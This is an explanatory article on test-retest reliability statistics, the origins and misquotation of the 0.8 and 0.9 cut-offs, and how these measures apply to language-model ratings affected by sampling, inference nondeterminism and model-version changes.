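# Test-retest reliability cut-offs and whether they apply to machine-generated ratings

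## What test-retest reliability is and why a model's ratings vary

Test-retest reliability is the consistency of scores when someone measures the same people or things twice with the same procedure. Psychologists use it to judge questionnaires and ability tests, and clinicians use it to judge measurements such as a joint's range of motion. The usual statistic is the correlation between the two sets of scores, called the test-retest correlation. Many researchers call a value above 0.8 good and a value above 0.9 excellent.

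Researchers now apply the same statistic and the same labels to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People use these models to grade essays, score other models' answers and sort text into categories. A machine rating is a score or label that a language model assigns in such a task. The same model can give the same essay a 4 in the morning and a 3 in the afternoon, even when the essay and instructions haven't changed. Anyone relying on the ratings needs to know how large that variation is compared with the real differences between essays.

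### Observed score, true score and error

School testing has the same problem. In *Understanding Reliability*, a teaching module for the National Council on Measurement in Education, Traub and Rowley describe 199 eighth-grade students who took two 30-item mathematics tests. The tests covered the same material and were designed to be equally difficult. Many students scored similarly on both, but one fell from 27 to 16 and another rose from 5 to 16.

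Classical test theory, which psychologists began to develop in the early twentieth century, treats every score as the sum of two parts:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, the number recorded on one occasion. T is the true score, the average the person would get over endless repetitions of the measurement. E is the error, the difference between X and T. Traub and Rowley imagine a student who takes the same test 100 times without learning anything or getting tired. The scores average 19.3, which estimates the true score, and have a standard deviation of 1.4.

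A true score can differ from the quality it is meant to measure, because error in this theory means only the scatter around the true score. A student with well-drilled test technique may score above her real ability every time, and then her true score is too high as well. Similarly, a model that always favours long essays gives them high true scores. A steady bias like this reduces validity, the extent to which scores support the interpretation or use made of them, but does not affect reliability.

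Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define the true score as the expected value of the observed score over replications. They stress that no definition of a replication is right for every purpose, so the investigator has to decide which conditions may change from one replication to the next. For machine ratings, the simplest replication is a run, which is one complete pass in which a model rates every item, each in a fresh context with no earlier conversation. An essay's true score is then the average rating it would get over infinitely many runs with the same model and prompt. Varying the wording of the prompt as well changes both the true score and the error. Generalizability theory, an extension of reliability theory, splits error among several such sources.

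### Reliability as a share of variance

Variance, the average squared distance of scores from their mean, measures how widely a set of scores spreads. If the errors have no connection with the true scores, the two variances simply add up. Reliability is the true part of the total:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Suppose a model rates several hundred essays on a scale from 1 to 5. If the true scores have a variance of 0.36 and the errors have a variance of 0.09, the observed ratings have a variance of 0.45 and the reliability is 0.36 / 0.45 = 0.80. Four fifths of the variance in the ratings then comes from differences between essays, and the rest comes from error. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) gives a made-up set of spine measurements with a true variance of 9.6 and an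 error variance of 12.8. The reliability of these measurements is 0.43, so more than half of their variance comes from error.

Nobody can compute this ratio from a single set of ratings, because true scores can't be observed. Traub and Rowley point out that an observed variance of 100 might consist of 90 parts true variance and 10 parts error, or of 40 and 60. A second set of scores for the same items makes it possible to tell these cases apart.

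Reliability can be estimated with the Pearson correlation, which is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Covariance is the average product of the two scores' distances from their means, and it is large when items that score high on one occasion also score high on the other. Two parallel measurements, X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂, share the same true scores T, and their errors have the same typical size. Their covariance is the sum of four covariances: T with T, T with E₂, E₁ with T, and E₁ with E₂. The last three are zero on average because the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. That leaves T with T, which is the true variance, 0.36 in the essay example. Each set of ratings has a standard deviation of √0.45, or about 0.67, so the product of the two standard deviations is 0.45. The correlation is therefore 0.36 / 0.45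 = 0.80, which is the reliability.

A correlation between two parallel measurements is already a share of variance, so it should not be squared, as readers may be used to doing in other fields. The correlation to square is the one between observed scores and true scores, which nobody can compute directly. In the example, that correlation is √0.80, or about 0.89.

Real measurements are only roughly parallel. People who take a test twice may look up answers in between, which changes their true scores. They may also remember their first answers and repeat them, right or wrong, which makes the errors on the two occasions similar and the correlation too high. Traub and Rowley therefore treat the correlations they found, 0.63 between two mathematics tests and 0.86 between two vocabulary tests, as approximations to the reliability.

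### The intraclass correlation and the standard error of measurement

A Pearson correlation measures how closely pairs of scores follow a straight line, which can be any line that rises. *The Case for Using the Repeatability Coefficient When Calculating Test–Retest Reliability* illustrates this with two fictional data sets that have correlations of 0.99 and 0.84, even though their points do not lie on the line where first and second scores are equal. If a model's second run added half a point to every essay's rating, the Pearson correlation between the runs would not change.

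The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a reliability coefficient based on variance components, the amounts of variance from different sources. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe its general form as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. In a repeat study, the variance of interest is the variance between the items. If the ratings from two runs are plotted against each other and there is no overall shift between the runs, a high ICC means that the points are spread out along the line of equality.

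Consistency forms of the ICC ignore a constant difference between runs, while absolute-agreement forms count it as unwanted variance. If every rating in the second run of the essay example were half a point higher, the two forms would give different values, both correct. The consistency ICC would still be 0.80. The shift would add a variance of 0.125 between the two runs, so the absolute-agreement ICC would be 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.125 + 0.09), or about 0.63.

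Neither coefficient has units, which makes it hard to see what a given value means for one essay. The standard error of measurement is the typical size of the error in one score, in the units of the scale:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

For the essays this is 0.67 × √0.20, or 0.30 points, which is also the square root of the error variance of 0.09. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the ratings fall within 0.3 points of the essay's true score and about 95% fall within 0.6. Lee and Harris warn that this is an overall figure and that the error usually differs between score levels. For example, a model might give an outstanding essay a 5 in every run but give a middling one a 3 in some runs and a 4 in others.

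### Kinds of reliability

Test-retest reliability is one of several kinds. They differ in what the investigator repeats, and hence in which variation enters the calculation as error.

| Kind | What the investigator repeats | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest | The same instrument on a second occasion | Changes from one occasion to the next |
| Internal consistency | Nothing; the parts of a single test stand in for repetitions | Disagreement among the parts |
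| Inter-rater | The scoring, by different raters | Differences between raters |
| Intra-rater | The scoring, by the same rater | One rater's inconsistency with himself or herself |

Internal consistency is popular because measuring it takes only one sitting. Its best-known coefficient, Cronbach's alpha, is calculated from the relationships among a test's questions. Alpha is no substitute for a retest, and Lee and Harris note that it leaves out the testing occasion as a source of error and so probably overstates reliability when consistency across occasions matters. It also can't be calculated for a test with only one task, such as a single essay, or for a model that returns one overall score per item. It could be calculated for a model that scores each essay on eight separate criteria.

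A language model doesn't fit the table neatly, since it is both the instrument and the rater. Koo and Li use "test-retest" for instruments such as self-report questionnaires, where no rater is involved or the rater hardly matters, and "intrarater" for one rater's repeated scores. By their definitions, a model that rates the same essays twice looks more like an intrarater case. A plainer name is run-to-run reliability, the reliability coefficient obtained when only the run changes and the model, prompt and items stay the same.

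The result also depends on how much of the procedure the investigator repeats. Mokkink, Boers and colleagues (2020), in *COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies*, point out that in medicine, reading the same scan twice measures something different from making a second scan and reading that. The same distinction applies when one model rates another model's answers. Rating the same answers again measures only the rater's variation, while rating new answers also includes variation in the model that wrote them.

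### How a model produces a rating

A request for a rating usually contains instructions, a scale and the item. The software cuts this text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain what follows. The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities:

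probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all tokens j

Here zᵢ is the raw score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. A component called the decoder then picks one token, usually at random according to these probabilities. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

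Hydari and Iqbal work through a case with four candidate tokens whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Let those tokens be the ratings 4, 3, 5 and 2 for one essay. The probabilities, and the average and standard deviation that follow from them, are:

| Temperature | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Rating 5 | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.087 | 0.869 | 0.043 | 3.95 | 0.36 |
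| 1.0 | 0.019 | 0.202 | 0.637 | 0.142 | 3.90 | 0.64 |
| 2.0 | 0.079 | 0.255 | 0.453 | 0.214 | 3.80 | 0.86 |

In the last two columns, the average is what classical test theory calls the true score, here for this essay over runs, and the standard deviation is the typical size of the error. A higher temperature increases the error and also changes the true score slightly.

At temperature 1, the default in Anthropic's developer documentation, more than a third of the runs in this example would return a rating other than 4. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes such sampling as the closest analogue to classical test-retest error. According to the chapter, sampling matters little for questions with a right or wrong answer, which most models answer the same way each time, and more for open-ended writing.

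Many people ask the model to write out its reasons before it gives the number, which creates more chances for the rating to vary. Each token the model chooses becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next one, so a different adjective in the first sentence can lead to a different argument and then to a different rating. Two runs may also word their reasons differently and arrive at the same number, which doesn't lower reliability because reliability depends only on the numbers.

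The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but depends entirely on its starting value, the seed. Two runs with the same seed produce the same text if everything else, including the raw scores, is identical. On a commercial service, the raw scores often differ between runs.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

One way to remove sampling is to set the temperature to zero. The softmax formula would then divide by zero, so the software usually just takes the most probable token at every step. With that rule, the essay in the example above would always get a 4. But according to Anthropic's documentation, even at a temperature of 0.0 "the results will not be fully deterministic".

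The variation begins with rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits for each value, so the order in which they add values can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

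Thinking Machines traces the variation in a model's output to batching. For speed, a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software divides up the additions differently at different batch sizes, which changes the raw scores very slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one scores higher, and the texts diverge from there. Thinking Machines disputes the common explanation that the many processors on a graphics chip finish, and so add their results, in an unpredictable order. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and got exactly the same result every time.

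To measure the effect, they sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the team replaced the standard routines with ones whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same. The replacement routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

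The count of 80 probably overstates the problem for ratings, because a 1,000-token biography has many places where two words are almost equally probable, while a one-digit rating has only one place where this can happen. A model that returns a bare number at temperature zero should vary only on items where two ratings are almost equally probable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size or the number or version of graphics chips can alter a model's responses significantly. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps, because a small rounding difference near the start can change the steps that follow and affect the accuracy of the answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats these numerical differences as shifts in the token probabilities themselves, so they may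 also affect results when the model samples at temperatures above zero.

Hydari and Iqbal advise reading "temperature zero" to mean only that the decoder no longer samples on purpose. People who run a model on their own machines can install routines that remove the batching effect, but customers of a commercial service generally cannot choose how the provider's server does its arithmetic.

### Changes of model behind a fixed name

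The model itself may also change while its name stays the same. Providers often offer a general name that points to a specific version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, for instance, the name "gpt-5.6" routes requests to "gpt-5.6-sol". If a provider points such a name at a newer model, an unchanged script begins to collect ratings from a different rater. OpenAI tells developers that the same messages may work differently from one dated version to the next, and recommends pinned versions, whose names each refer to one fixed release.

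Pinning the model name and seed does not remove every source of variation. When OpenAI (2023) introduced a seed setting, it promised only "mostly deterministic" outputs. It also attached a "system fingerprint" to each response, a code for the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other settings. Two runs with different fingerprints came from different systems, even if the model name and seed were identical.

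Sampling scatters an essay's ratings around one true score, which the average of many runs approaches. A new version of the model can have different true scores, and averaging its runs will not recover the old ones. If the new version rates every essay half a point higher, the Pearson correlation between old and new ratings will not reflect the shift. Two runs on the same afternoon will usually miss a change of version. If the runs are six months apart, a single coefficient may combine the effect of a version change with sampling noise, unless the investigator has recorded which version produced each set of ratings.

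## Where the 0.8 and 0.9 cut-offs came from

Researchers often cite *Psychometric Theory*, a textbook by the American psychologist Jum Nunnally, to show that a measure is reliable enough. The 1978 edition has a short section on standards of reliability, which *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006) quotes at length. Nunnally gave 0.80 and 0.90 there, along with 0.70 and 0.95, and tied each number to a particular use. The labels "good" and "excellent" come from grading schemes by other authors, who disagree about where each grade begins. Nunnally did not apply those labels to any of the numbers in that section.

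### What Nunnally recommended

Nunnally wrote that how reliable scores need to be depends on how people use them. He considered 0.70 sufficient in the early stages of research, because working with modestly reliable instruments saves time and energy, and 0.80 adequate for basic research. For important decisions that depend on one person's exact score, he set 0.90 as the minimum and 0.95 as the desirable standard.

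Basic researchers can live with 0.80 because they mostly study correlations and differences between group averages. Errors in individual scores largely cancel out in the average of a big group. They do weaken correlations, but by a predictable amount:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Suppose two traits have a true correlation of 0.50. If a researcher measures both with a reliability of 0.80, the expected correlation is 0.40, and with a reliability of 0.70 it is 0.35. For an 80% chance of detecting the relationship at the usual 5% significance level, she would need about 29 people with perfect measures, 47 at a reliability of 0.80, and 62 at 0.70. A larger sample can make up for poor reliability, but it takes more time and money.

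A larger sample doesn't make a decision about one person more accurate, because that decision depends on the person's own score. Nunnally found it "frightening to think that any measurement error is permitted" in such cases. He pointed out that even at a reliability of 0.90, the standard error of measurement is almost a third of the standard deviation. The standard error is the standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − reliability), and √(1 − 0.90) is 0.32. The table repeats this calculation for all four of his reliability values and gives the results in points on a test with a standard deviation of 15, which most IQ tests use.

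| Reliability | Nunnally's use for it | Standard error as a share of the standard deviation | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Early research | 0.55 | 8.2 |
| 0.80 | Basic research | 0.45 | 6.7 |
| 0.90 | Minimum for important decisions about a person | 0.32 | 4.7 |
| 0.95 | Desirable for such decisions | 0.22 | 3.4 |

If this test has a pass mark of 110 and its errors follow a bell curve, a candidate whose true score is 114 fails about 28% of the time when the reliability is 0.80, about 20% at 0.90, and about 12% at 0.95.

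Reliability also becomes harder to improve near the top of the scale. The model-rated essays in the earlier example had a true variance of 0.36, an error variance of 0.09 and a reliability of 0.80. Someone would have to cut the error variance to 0.04 to reach 0.90, and to about 0.02 to reach 0.95.

This arithmetic explains why Nunnally wanted a higher reliability when more depended on a single score, but not why the minimum should be 0.90 rather than 0.88 or 0.92. The exact cut-offs are one experienced psychologist's judgement, rounded to convenient values.

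### How researchers misquoted him

Lance and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers who cited Nunnally had followed his advice. They searched a citation index for articles published from 2000 to 2004 in 11 organisational research journals, and found 90 citations of his 1978 book. Fifty concerned other subjects, such as how to develop a scale. The remaining 40 cited Nunnally for a cut-off of 0.70.

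Twenty-six of those 40 articles applied the 0.70 cut-off to basic or applied research, for which Nunnally had recommended at least 0.80. Only four used it as he intended, for scale development or early-stage research. Eight used scales with reliability below 0.70 anyway, and two mentioned 0.70 in the abstract as a conventional standard. A typical article reported that its scales exceeded "the minimum standard of .70 suggested by Nunnally".

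Lance and colleagues suspect that few of the researchers in their sample would have said they were saving time and energy in a new field. They conclude that Nunnally's standard for most of the purposes in that sample was 0.80. Another textbook of the period, by Carmines and Zeller, also recommended at least 0.80 for widely used scales.

Many authors had also narrowed his advice to one statistic, and some cited him for a minimum value of Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. According to Lance and colleagues, his section on standards does not mention alpha or any other method of estimating reliability. He was writing about reliability in general, so the passage does not specifically support a cut-off for test-retest correlations either.

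The same article documents how other rules of thumb changed as people repeated them. In 1980 the statisticians Bentler and Bonett wrote that statistical models scoring below 0.9 on certain measures of fit "can usually be improved substantially". Of 32 later articles that used a 0.90 cut-off and cited them, 22 credited them with the different claim that models above 0.90 fit well, and only two reported the original remark accurately. Lance and colleagues also traced a 0.70 cut-off for agreement within groups to two apparent sources, one of which was a telephone call.

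Their count covers one field over five years and concerns only 0.70, so it doesn't show how often researchers misuse 0.80 or 0.90. It does show that researchers can keep using a cut-off for decades after most of them have forgotten the conditions attached to it.

### Grading schemes in use today

Koo and Li grade an intraclass correlation as poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, good from 0.75 to 0.9 and excellent above 0.9. They credit these bands to a textbook by Portney and Watkins and suggest them for studies with at least 30 varied subjects and at least three raters. They also say there are no standard values for acceptable reliability.

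Koo and Li apply their bands to the 95% confidence interval, though many people who quote the bands do not. The interval is the range of plausible values for the true coefficient, given that the study covered only a sample. In one of their examples, three raters measure 30 subjects and the coefficient is 0.932, with an interval from 0.879 to 0.965. Koo and Li call this reliability "good" to "excellent", although the estimate alone would be "excellent". In another, a researcher measures 35 patients with curved spines three times each and gets 0.78, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.84, so the reliability is "moderate" to "good".

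The rule matters a great deal for small studies of machine ratings. Suppose two runs of a model produce a coefficient of 0.82. By a standard approximation, the confidence interval for 30 essays is about 0.65 to 0.91, which spans three grades. For 100 essays it is 0.74 to 0.88, which still extends slightly into the moderate band. For 200 essays it is 0.77 to 0.86, which is entirely within the "good" band.

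In a handbook they published in 2008, the clinical psychologists John Hunsley and Eric Mash graded test-retest reliability by the time between the two tests instead of by the size of the correlation. *Evidence-Based Assessment as an Integrative Model for Applying Psychological Science* (Youngstrom, Van Meter and colleagues, 2017), which Hunsley co-authored, reprints an extended version of their grid. Every grade requires a correlation of at least 0.70. An instrument is adequate if most of the evidence shows this over several days or weeks, good if it does so over several months, and excellent if it does so over a year or longer.

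A correlation of 0.71 over a year therefore earns a higher grade than one of 0.95 over two weeks. This makes sense for a lasting characteristic such as a personality trait, since people have more time to change their answers over a year. For characteristics that change faster, Youngstrom and colleagues note that the investigator must choose a suitable interval. The shortest interval in the grid is several days, so the grid has no grade for two runs of a model on the same afternoon.

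Other researchers count a long interval between tests as a defect. *Measurement properties of Chinese-version assessment tools of self-efficacy* reviews questionnaires that measure how confident people with rheumatoid arthritis feel about managing their illness. The reviewers followed COSMIN, a set of guidelines for judging health measurements, and considered about two weeks the best interval. They rated one study's method "inadequate" because its interval was six months, which is long enough to count towards a grade of "good" in Hunsley and Mash's grid.

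Hunsley and Mash's grades show whether scores stay stable over time, while the COSMIN reviewers wanted to know how much error the questionnaire introduces. A patient's confidence can really change in six months, and a low correlation would then be weak evidence of error in the questionnaire. The reviewers also used a single pass mark, an intraclass correlation of 0.7. Six studies reported values from 0.719 to 0.984, and the reviewers rated all six "sufficient".

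The European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA) published the most recent scheme in its *Model for the Review, Description and Evaluation of Psychological and Educational Tests* (2025), a form for expert reviewers. It builds on criteria that Dutch, Spanish and British psychologists had developed for their own countries. A retest correlation is inadequate below 0.60, adequate from 0.60, good from 0.70 and excellent from 0.80. For high-stakes decisions such as hiring, each boundary rises by 0.10, so good starts at 0.80 and excellent at 0.90.

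EFPA bases its guidance on the need for a small standard error of measurement. Like Nunnally, it requires higher reliability for decisions about individuals than for decisions about groups. It offers the values "for guidance only" and tells reviewers to judge the overall grade themselves instead of averaging the separate grades. When a test has several scales, reviewers use the median. In EFPA's example of a test with 15 scales, five have retest correlations below 0.60, six fall between 0.60 and 0.70, and four are above 0.70. The median is in the 0.60s, so the test is rated adequate.

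Reviewers also grade the size of the retest study. EFPA typically regards fewer than 100 people as inadequate, 100 to 200 as adequate and more than 200 as large. The highest rating requires a good range of adequate to large studies. EFPA wrote these figures for people taking tests, but they are a sensible guide for machine ratings too, because the precision of a correlation depends on the number of people or essays measured. By this standard, a retest on 30 essays is inadequate however high its coefficient, which is consistent with the wide confidence interval calculated above.

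Some organisations set a simple minimum. The Buros Center for Testing's *CCC Standards* (2017), training material for people who review tests for California's community colleges, gives 0.75 for test-retest reliability and 0.80 for internal consistency. Its minimum sample is 50 students, and it requires test publishers to report the standard error of measurement.

### Labels for a coefficient of 0.82

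The table applies these schemes to a single coefficient of 0.82. The result for Hunsley and Mash's grid is based on the assumption that most of the available evidence shows a similar value.

| Scheme | Conditions | Label for 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| Common convention | None | Good |
| Nunnally | Early research | Sufficient |
| Nunnally | Basic research | Adequate |
| Nunnally | Important decisions about one person | Below the minimum |
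| Koo and Li | Two runs, 30 items | Moderate to excellent |
| Koo and Li | Two runs, 200 items | Good |
| Hunsley and Mash's grid, in Youngstrom and colleagues | Several days or weeks between tests | Adequate |
| Hunsley and Mash's grid, in Youngstrom and colleagues | Several months | Good |
| Hunsley and Mash's grid, in Youngstrom and colleagues | A year or longer | Excellent |
| EFPA | Ordinary use | Excellent |
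| EFPA | High-stakes decisions | Good |
| COSMIN, as the arthritis reviewers applied it | About two weeks between tests | Sufficient |
| Buros Center for Testing | College tests | Meets the minimum |

Some of these differences are only a matter of vocabulary. Nunnally's "adequate" and EFPA's "excellent" both mean that a researcher can use the scores. But the two do disagree about important decisions. For a hiring test, EFPA would call a retest correlation of 0.82 good and one of 0.72 adequate, while Nunnally would have accepted neither. This may be partly because employers often combine several scales into one score. EFPA notes that scales with reliabilities around 0.70 can add up to a composite in the 0.90s, and it tells reviewers to grade the composite if that is the score people use. The two standards still conflict when an employer relies on one scale alone.

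These schemes mostly use the familiar labels, good from 0.80 and excellent from 0.90, for coefficients other than test-retest correlations. EFPA uses these boundaries for internal consistency and for the correlation between two versions of a test. Youngstrom and colleagues use them for Cronbach's alpha and for intraclass correlations between raters. For test-retest correlations, only EFPA's high-stakes bands match these cut-offs.

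It makes sense for schemes to set a lower cut-off for retests, because day-to-day changes count as error in a retest but hardly affect alpha. The same instrument will often have a lower retest correlation than alpha. EFPA explicitly accepts more change over longer intervals. Anyone who requires 0.80 before calling an ordinary retest good is stricter than EFPA, and may have taken the number from a different kind of reliability.

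Machine ratings probably don't deserve the same leniency. People's moods and abilities change between sittings, but a model that rates an essay twice is given the same text both times, so changes in the essays can't explain a low correlation between its two runs.

### Why the US testing Standards set no number

EFPA takes its terminology from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations published in 2014. The *Standards* call for more precision as the consequences of a decision grow, but they do not set a minimum coefficient for any use. A score should be more reliable if it leads to a decision that is hard to reverse, such as rejecting an applicant to a professional school. Lower reliability may be enough if other information will confirm the decision or if a mistake is easy to correct.

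This is close to Nunnally's reasoning, without his numbers. Liljequist and colleagues also mention the usual labels for the intraclass correlation, but add that whether a value is good enough should depend on the intended use. Hunsley and Mash (2020), in *The Role of Assessment in Evidence-Based Practice*, argue that evidence about a test always depends on the sample and the purpose. They think it may be misleading to ask which test for a condition has the best evidence, because a good screening test may be a poor way to track a patient's progress. They hold this view even though they had devised a grid of grades.

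### The case for having conventions

Even if the right level of reliability depends on the use, there is reason to agree on numbers. The best one is that shared numbers make it easier to compare evidence and to notice when it is missing. Every chapter in Hunsley and Mash's 2008 handbook presented its evidence in the same format. According to Youngstrom and colleagues, this format helped readers find what they needed quickly and exposed gaps where nobody had studied an important property of a test. A missing retest study could go unmentioned in an ordinary review, but it leaves a visibly empty cell in a grid.

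Agreed thresholds also help people who have to prepare or judge many applications. The National Quality Forum (NQF) is a US organisation that evaluates measures of health-care quality. For agreement between raters, its *Draft Acceptable Reliability Thresholds* (2021) put values below 0.7 in the unacceptable range and values of 0.9 or more in the high range. NQF staff wanted to give more clarity to the developers who test a measure and the committees that evaluate it. A developer who knows the threshold in advance can plan a large enough study, and a committee that has applied the threshold to one developer will find it awkward to waive it for the next.

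A cut-off agreed on beforehand also guards researchers against wishful thinking. A researcher who spends months collecting ratings and gets a reliability of 0.62 has a strong incentive to decide that 0.62 is acceptable. If the field expects 0.80, she can still argue that, but she has to do it openly. Even the misquoted version of Nunnally's advice had this benefit. Eight of the articles that Lance and colleagues counted cited the 0.70 cut-off while reporting scales that fell below it, so readers could see the shortfall.

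For this purpose, agreeing on a threshold before the results come in matters more than its exact value, and 0.78 would work about as well as 0.80. People also need to agree on what the number refers to, because 0.80 from 200 people retested after two weeks means something different from 0.80 from 30 people retested after an hour. EFPA's reviewers therefore record the sample size, the retest interval and how well the sample matches the intended test takers alongside the coefficient.

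## What a coefficient above the cut-off does not show

A coefficient of 0.80, even from a large, well-documented retest study, does not by itself show how reliable the instrument would be in a less varied group, or how far one person's score may be from the true one. Psychologists and medical statisticians found these limits in work with people, and most of the arithmetic applies directly to ratings from a model.

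### The same error in a more varied sample

Reliability is a share of variance, so it depends on how much the essays differ as well as how much error the ratings contain. Suppose the error in a model's ratings has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, whichever essays it rates. The table gives the reliability for three sets of essays. The last column shows how often a single run would put two randomly chosen essays in the right order if true scores and errors are both normally distributed.

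| Standard deviation of true scores | True variance | Error variance | Reliability | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 85% |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 75% |

By the usual labels, the model's reliability is excellent on the first set, good on the second and far below good on the third, although its ratings are equally precise on all three.

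A few extreme items can produce this difference. Replacing ten of 100 essays like those in the last row with very weak ones, whose true scores average three points lower, raises the true variance from 0.09 to 0.90 and the reliability from 0.50 to 0.91. The model is no better than before at ordering the other 90 essays.

In *Reliability and Measurement Error in the Presence of Homogeneity*, Pike and Hudson describe a questionnaire with 27 subscales that Hudson helped to develop. Hudson wanted each subscale to reach a Cronbach's alpha of 0.80. In a sample of more than 300 social work students, 26 of them did, but the aggression subscale reached only 0.71. Its standard error of measurement was only 2.70 on a raw score from 10 to 70. The developers concluded that social work students are unusually unaggressive and all score about the same, so they kept the subscale unchanged. In a later study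 of veterans, the aggression subscale had an alpha of 0.88. If the standard error was the same in both groups, the standard deviation of the scores must have been about 5.0 points among the students and 7.8 among the veterans.

The effect also appears within a single data set. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) compares two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The 17 subjects were Bland's colleagues and family, whom he chose to cover a wide range of readings. The correlation between the meters was 0.94 across all subjects, but 0.88 for those below 500 litres a minute and 0.90 for those above it. Bland and Altman point out that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well in both halves of the range than they do overall.

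For this reason, many psychologists say that a reliability belongs to one use of an instrument with one group, not to the instrument itself. Lee (2026), in *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?*, cites an analysis of a well-known self-esteem questionnaire whose reliability ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 across 34 samples. Lee also calculated reliability for 889 public data sets. In 21 of them, by the stricter of the two main coefficients, people's scores varied less than measurement error alone would predict, so the instruments could not rank those people meaningfully.

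The coefficient arguably should depend on how much the essays vary in quality. An error of 0.3 points hardly matters when they range from dreadful to superb, but it matters a lot when nearly all of them are competent, and someone ranking the competent ones needs to know that the coefficient for them is 0.50. This justifies relying on the coefficient when the study's sample resembles the material the user will rate, but not quoting 0.92 from a varied sample and then applying the model to a uniform one.

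There is a correction for that situation, which Pike and Hudson take from Nunnally:

reliability in the new group = 1 − error variance / observed variance in the new group

For essays whose ratings have an observed variance of 0.18, this gives 1 − 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.50. The formula works only if the error is about the same in both groups. Pike and Hudson say this assumption is usually sensible, but a model may well be less consistent on middling essays than on extreme ones.

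### A constant shift leaves the correlation at 1

Suppose five essays get the ratings 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 in one run and 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 in the next. Each essay's rating is one point higher in the second run, so the Pearson correlation is exactly 1. But if the pass mark is 4, one essay passes in the first run and four pass in the second.

A change of scale has no effect on the correlation either. Bland and Altman give the example of calipers that measure a fold of skin and so record two thicknesses of fat. Halving each reading gives the single thickness. The two sets of numbers correlate perfectly, but they can't be mixed in the same table because one is always twice the other. Barrett (2017), in *The EFPA Test-Review Model*, argues that a Pearson correlation is not an estimate of reliability, because it discards the size of the scores. Barrett works for a test company and rejects much of standard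 test theory, but this argument doesn't depend on the rest of his case.

Bland and Altman recommend looking at the differences between paired measurements. The method takes a few steps:

1. Subtract one measurement from the other for each person.
2. Take the mean of the differences, which estimates any constant shift.
3. Take their standard deviation, which measures the remaining scatter.
4. Calculate the mean plus and minus two standard deviations. About 95% of differences should fall between these limits of agreement.
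5. Plot each difference against the average of the pair, to see whether disagreement grows with the size of the measurement.

Readings from the two breathing meters had a correlation of 0.94, which did not show how much the meters disagreed. The mean difference was only −2.1 litres a minute, but the standard deviation of the differences was 38.8, which puts the limits at −79.7 and 75.5. One meter could read 80 litres a minute below the other or 76 above it, and Bland and Altman considered this unacceptable for clinical purposes. With only 17 people the limits are imprecise, but even on the most favourable reading of the data the meters disagreed too much.

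The data also include two readings of each person with the same meter, so they can serve as a small retest study. The correlation between the first and second readings on the smaller meter is 0.97, well inside the "excellent" band. Yet the standard deviation of the differences was 28.2 litres a minute, so two readings of the same person could easily differ by up to 56. One subject's readings differed by more, at 364 and then 460. The correlation is high because the subjects' lungs differed so much, with readings from about 230 to 660.

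The differences between two sets of measurements can also show that they agree well enough. Bland and Altman compared two ways of measuring the oxygen in a patient's blood and found limits of agreement of −2.0 and 2.8 percentage points. These were narrow enough for them to be confident that doctors could use the newer method in place of the old one, even though its readings were slightly lower on average.

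A constant shift in ratings doesn't change a ranking if one run covers all the essays. A teacher who needs the ten best essays will get the same ten if every rating goes up by a point. But if the model rates half of them on Monday and the other half on Tuesday, when its ratings are a point higher, Tuesday's essays can take places in the top ten from better ones rated on Monday. The correlation between a full Monday run and a full Tuesday run would still be 1.

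The absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation counts a shift as error, but it also depends on how varied the sample is. In the earlier essay example, a half-point shift lowered this coefficient from 0.80 to 0.63. With the same error and the same shift, but true scores that have a standard deviation of 1.0, it would be 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.125 + 0.09), or 0.82. The coefficient can therefore be "good" despite a half-point shift if the essays vary enough.

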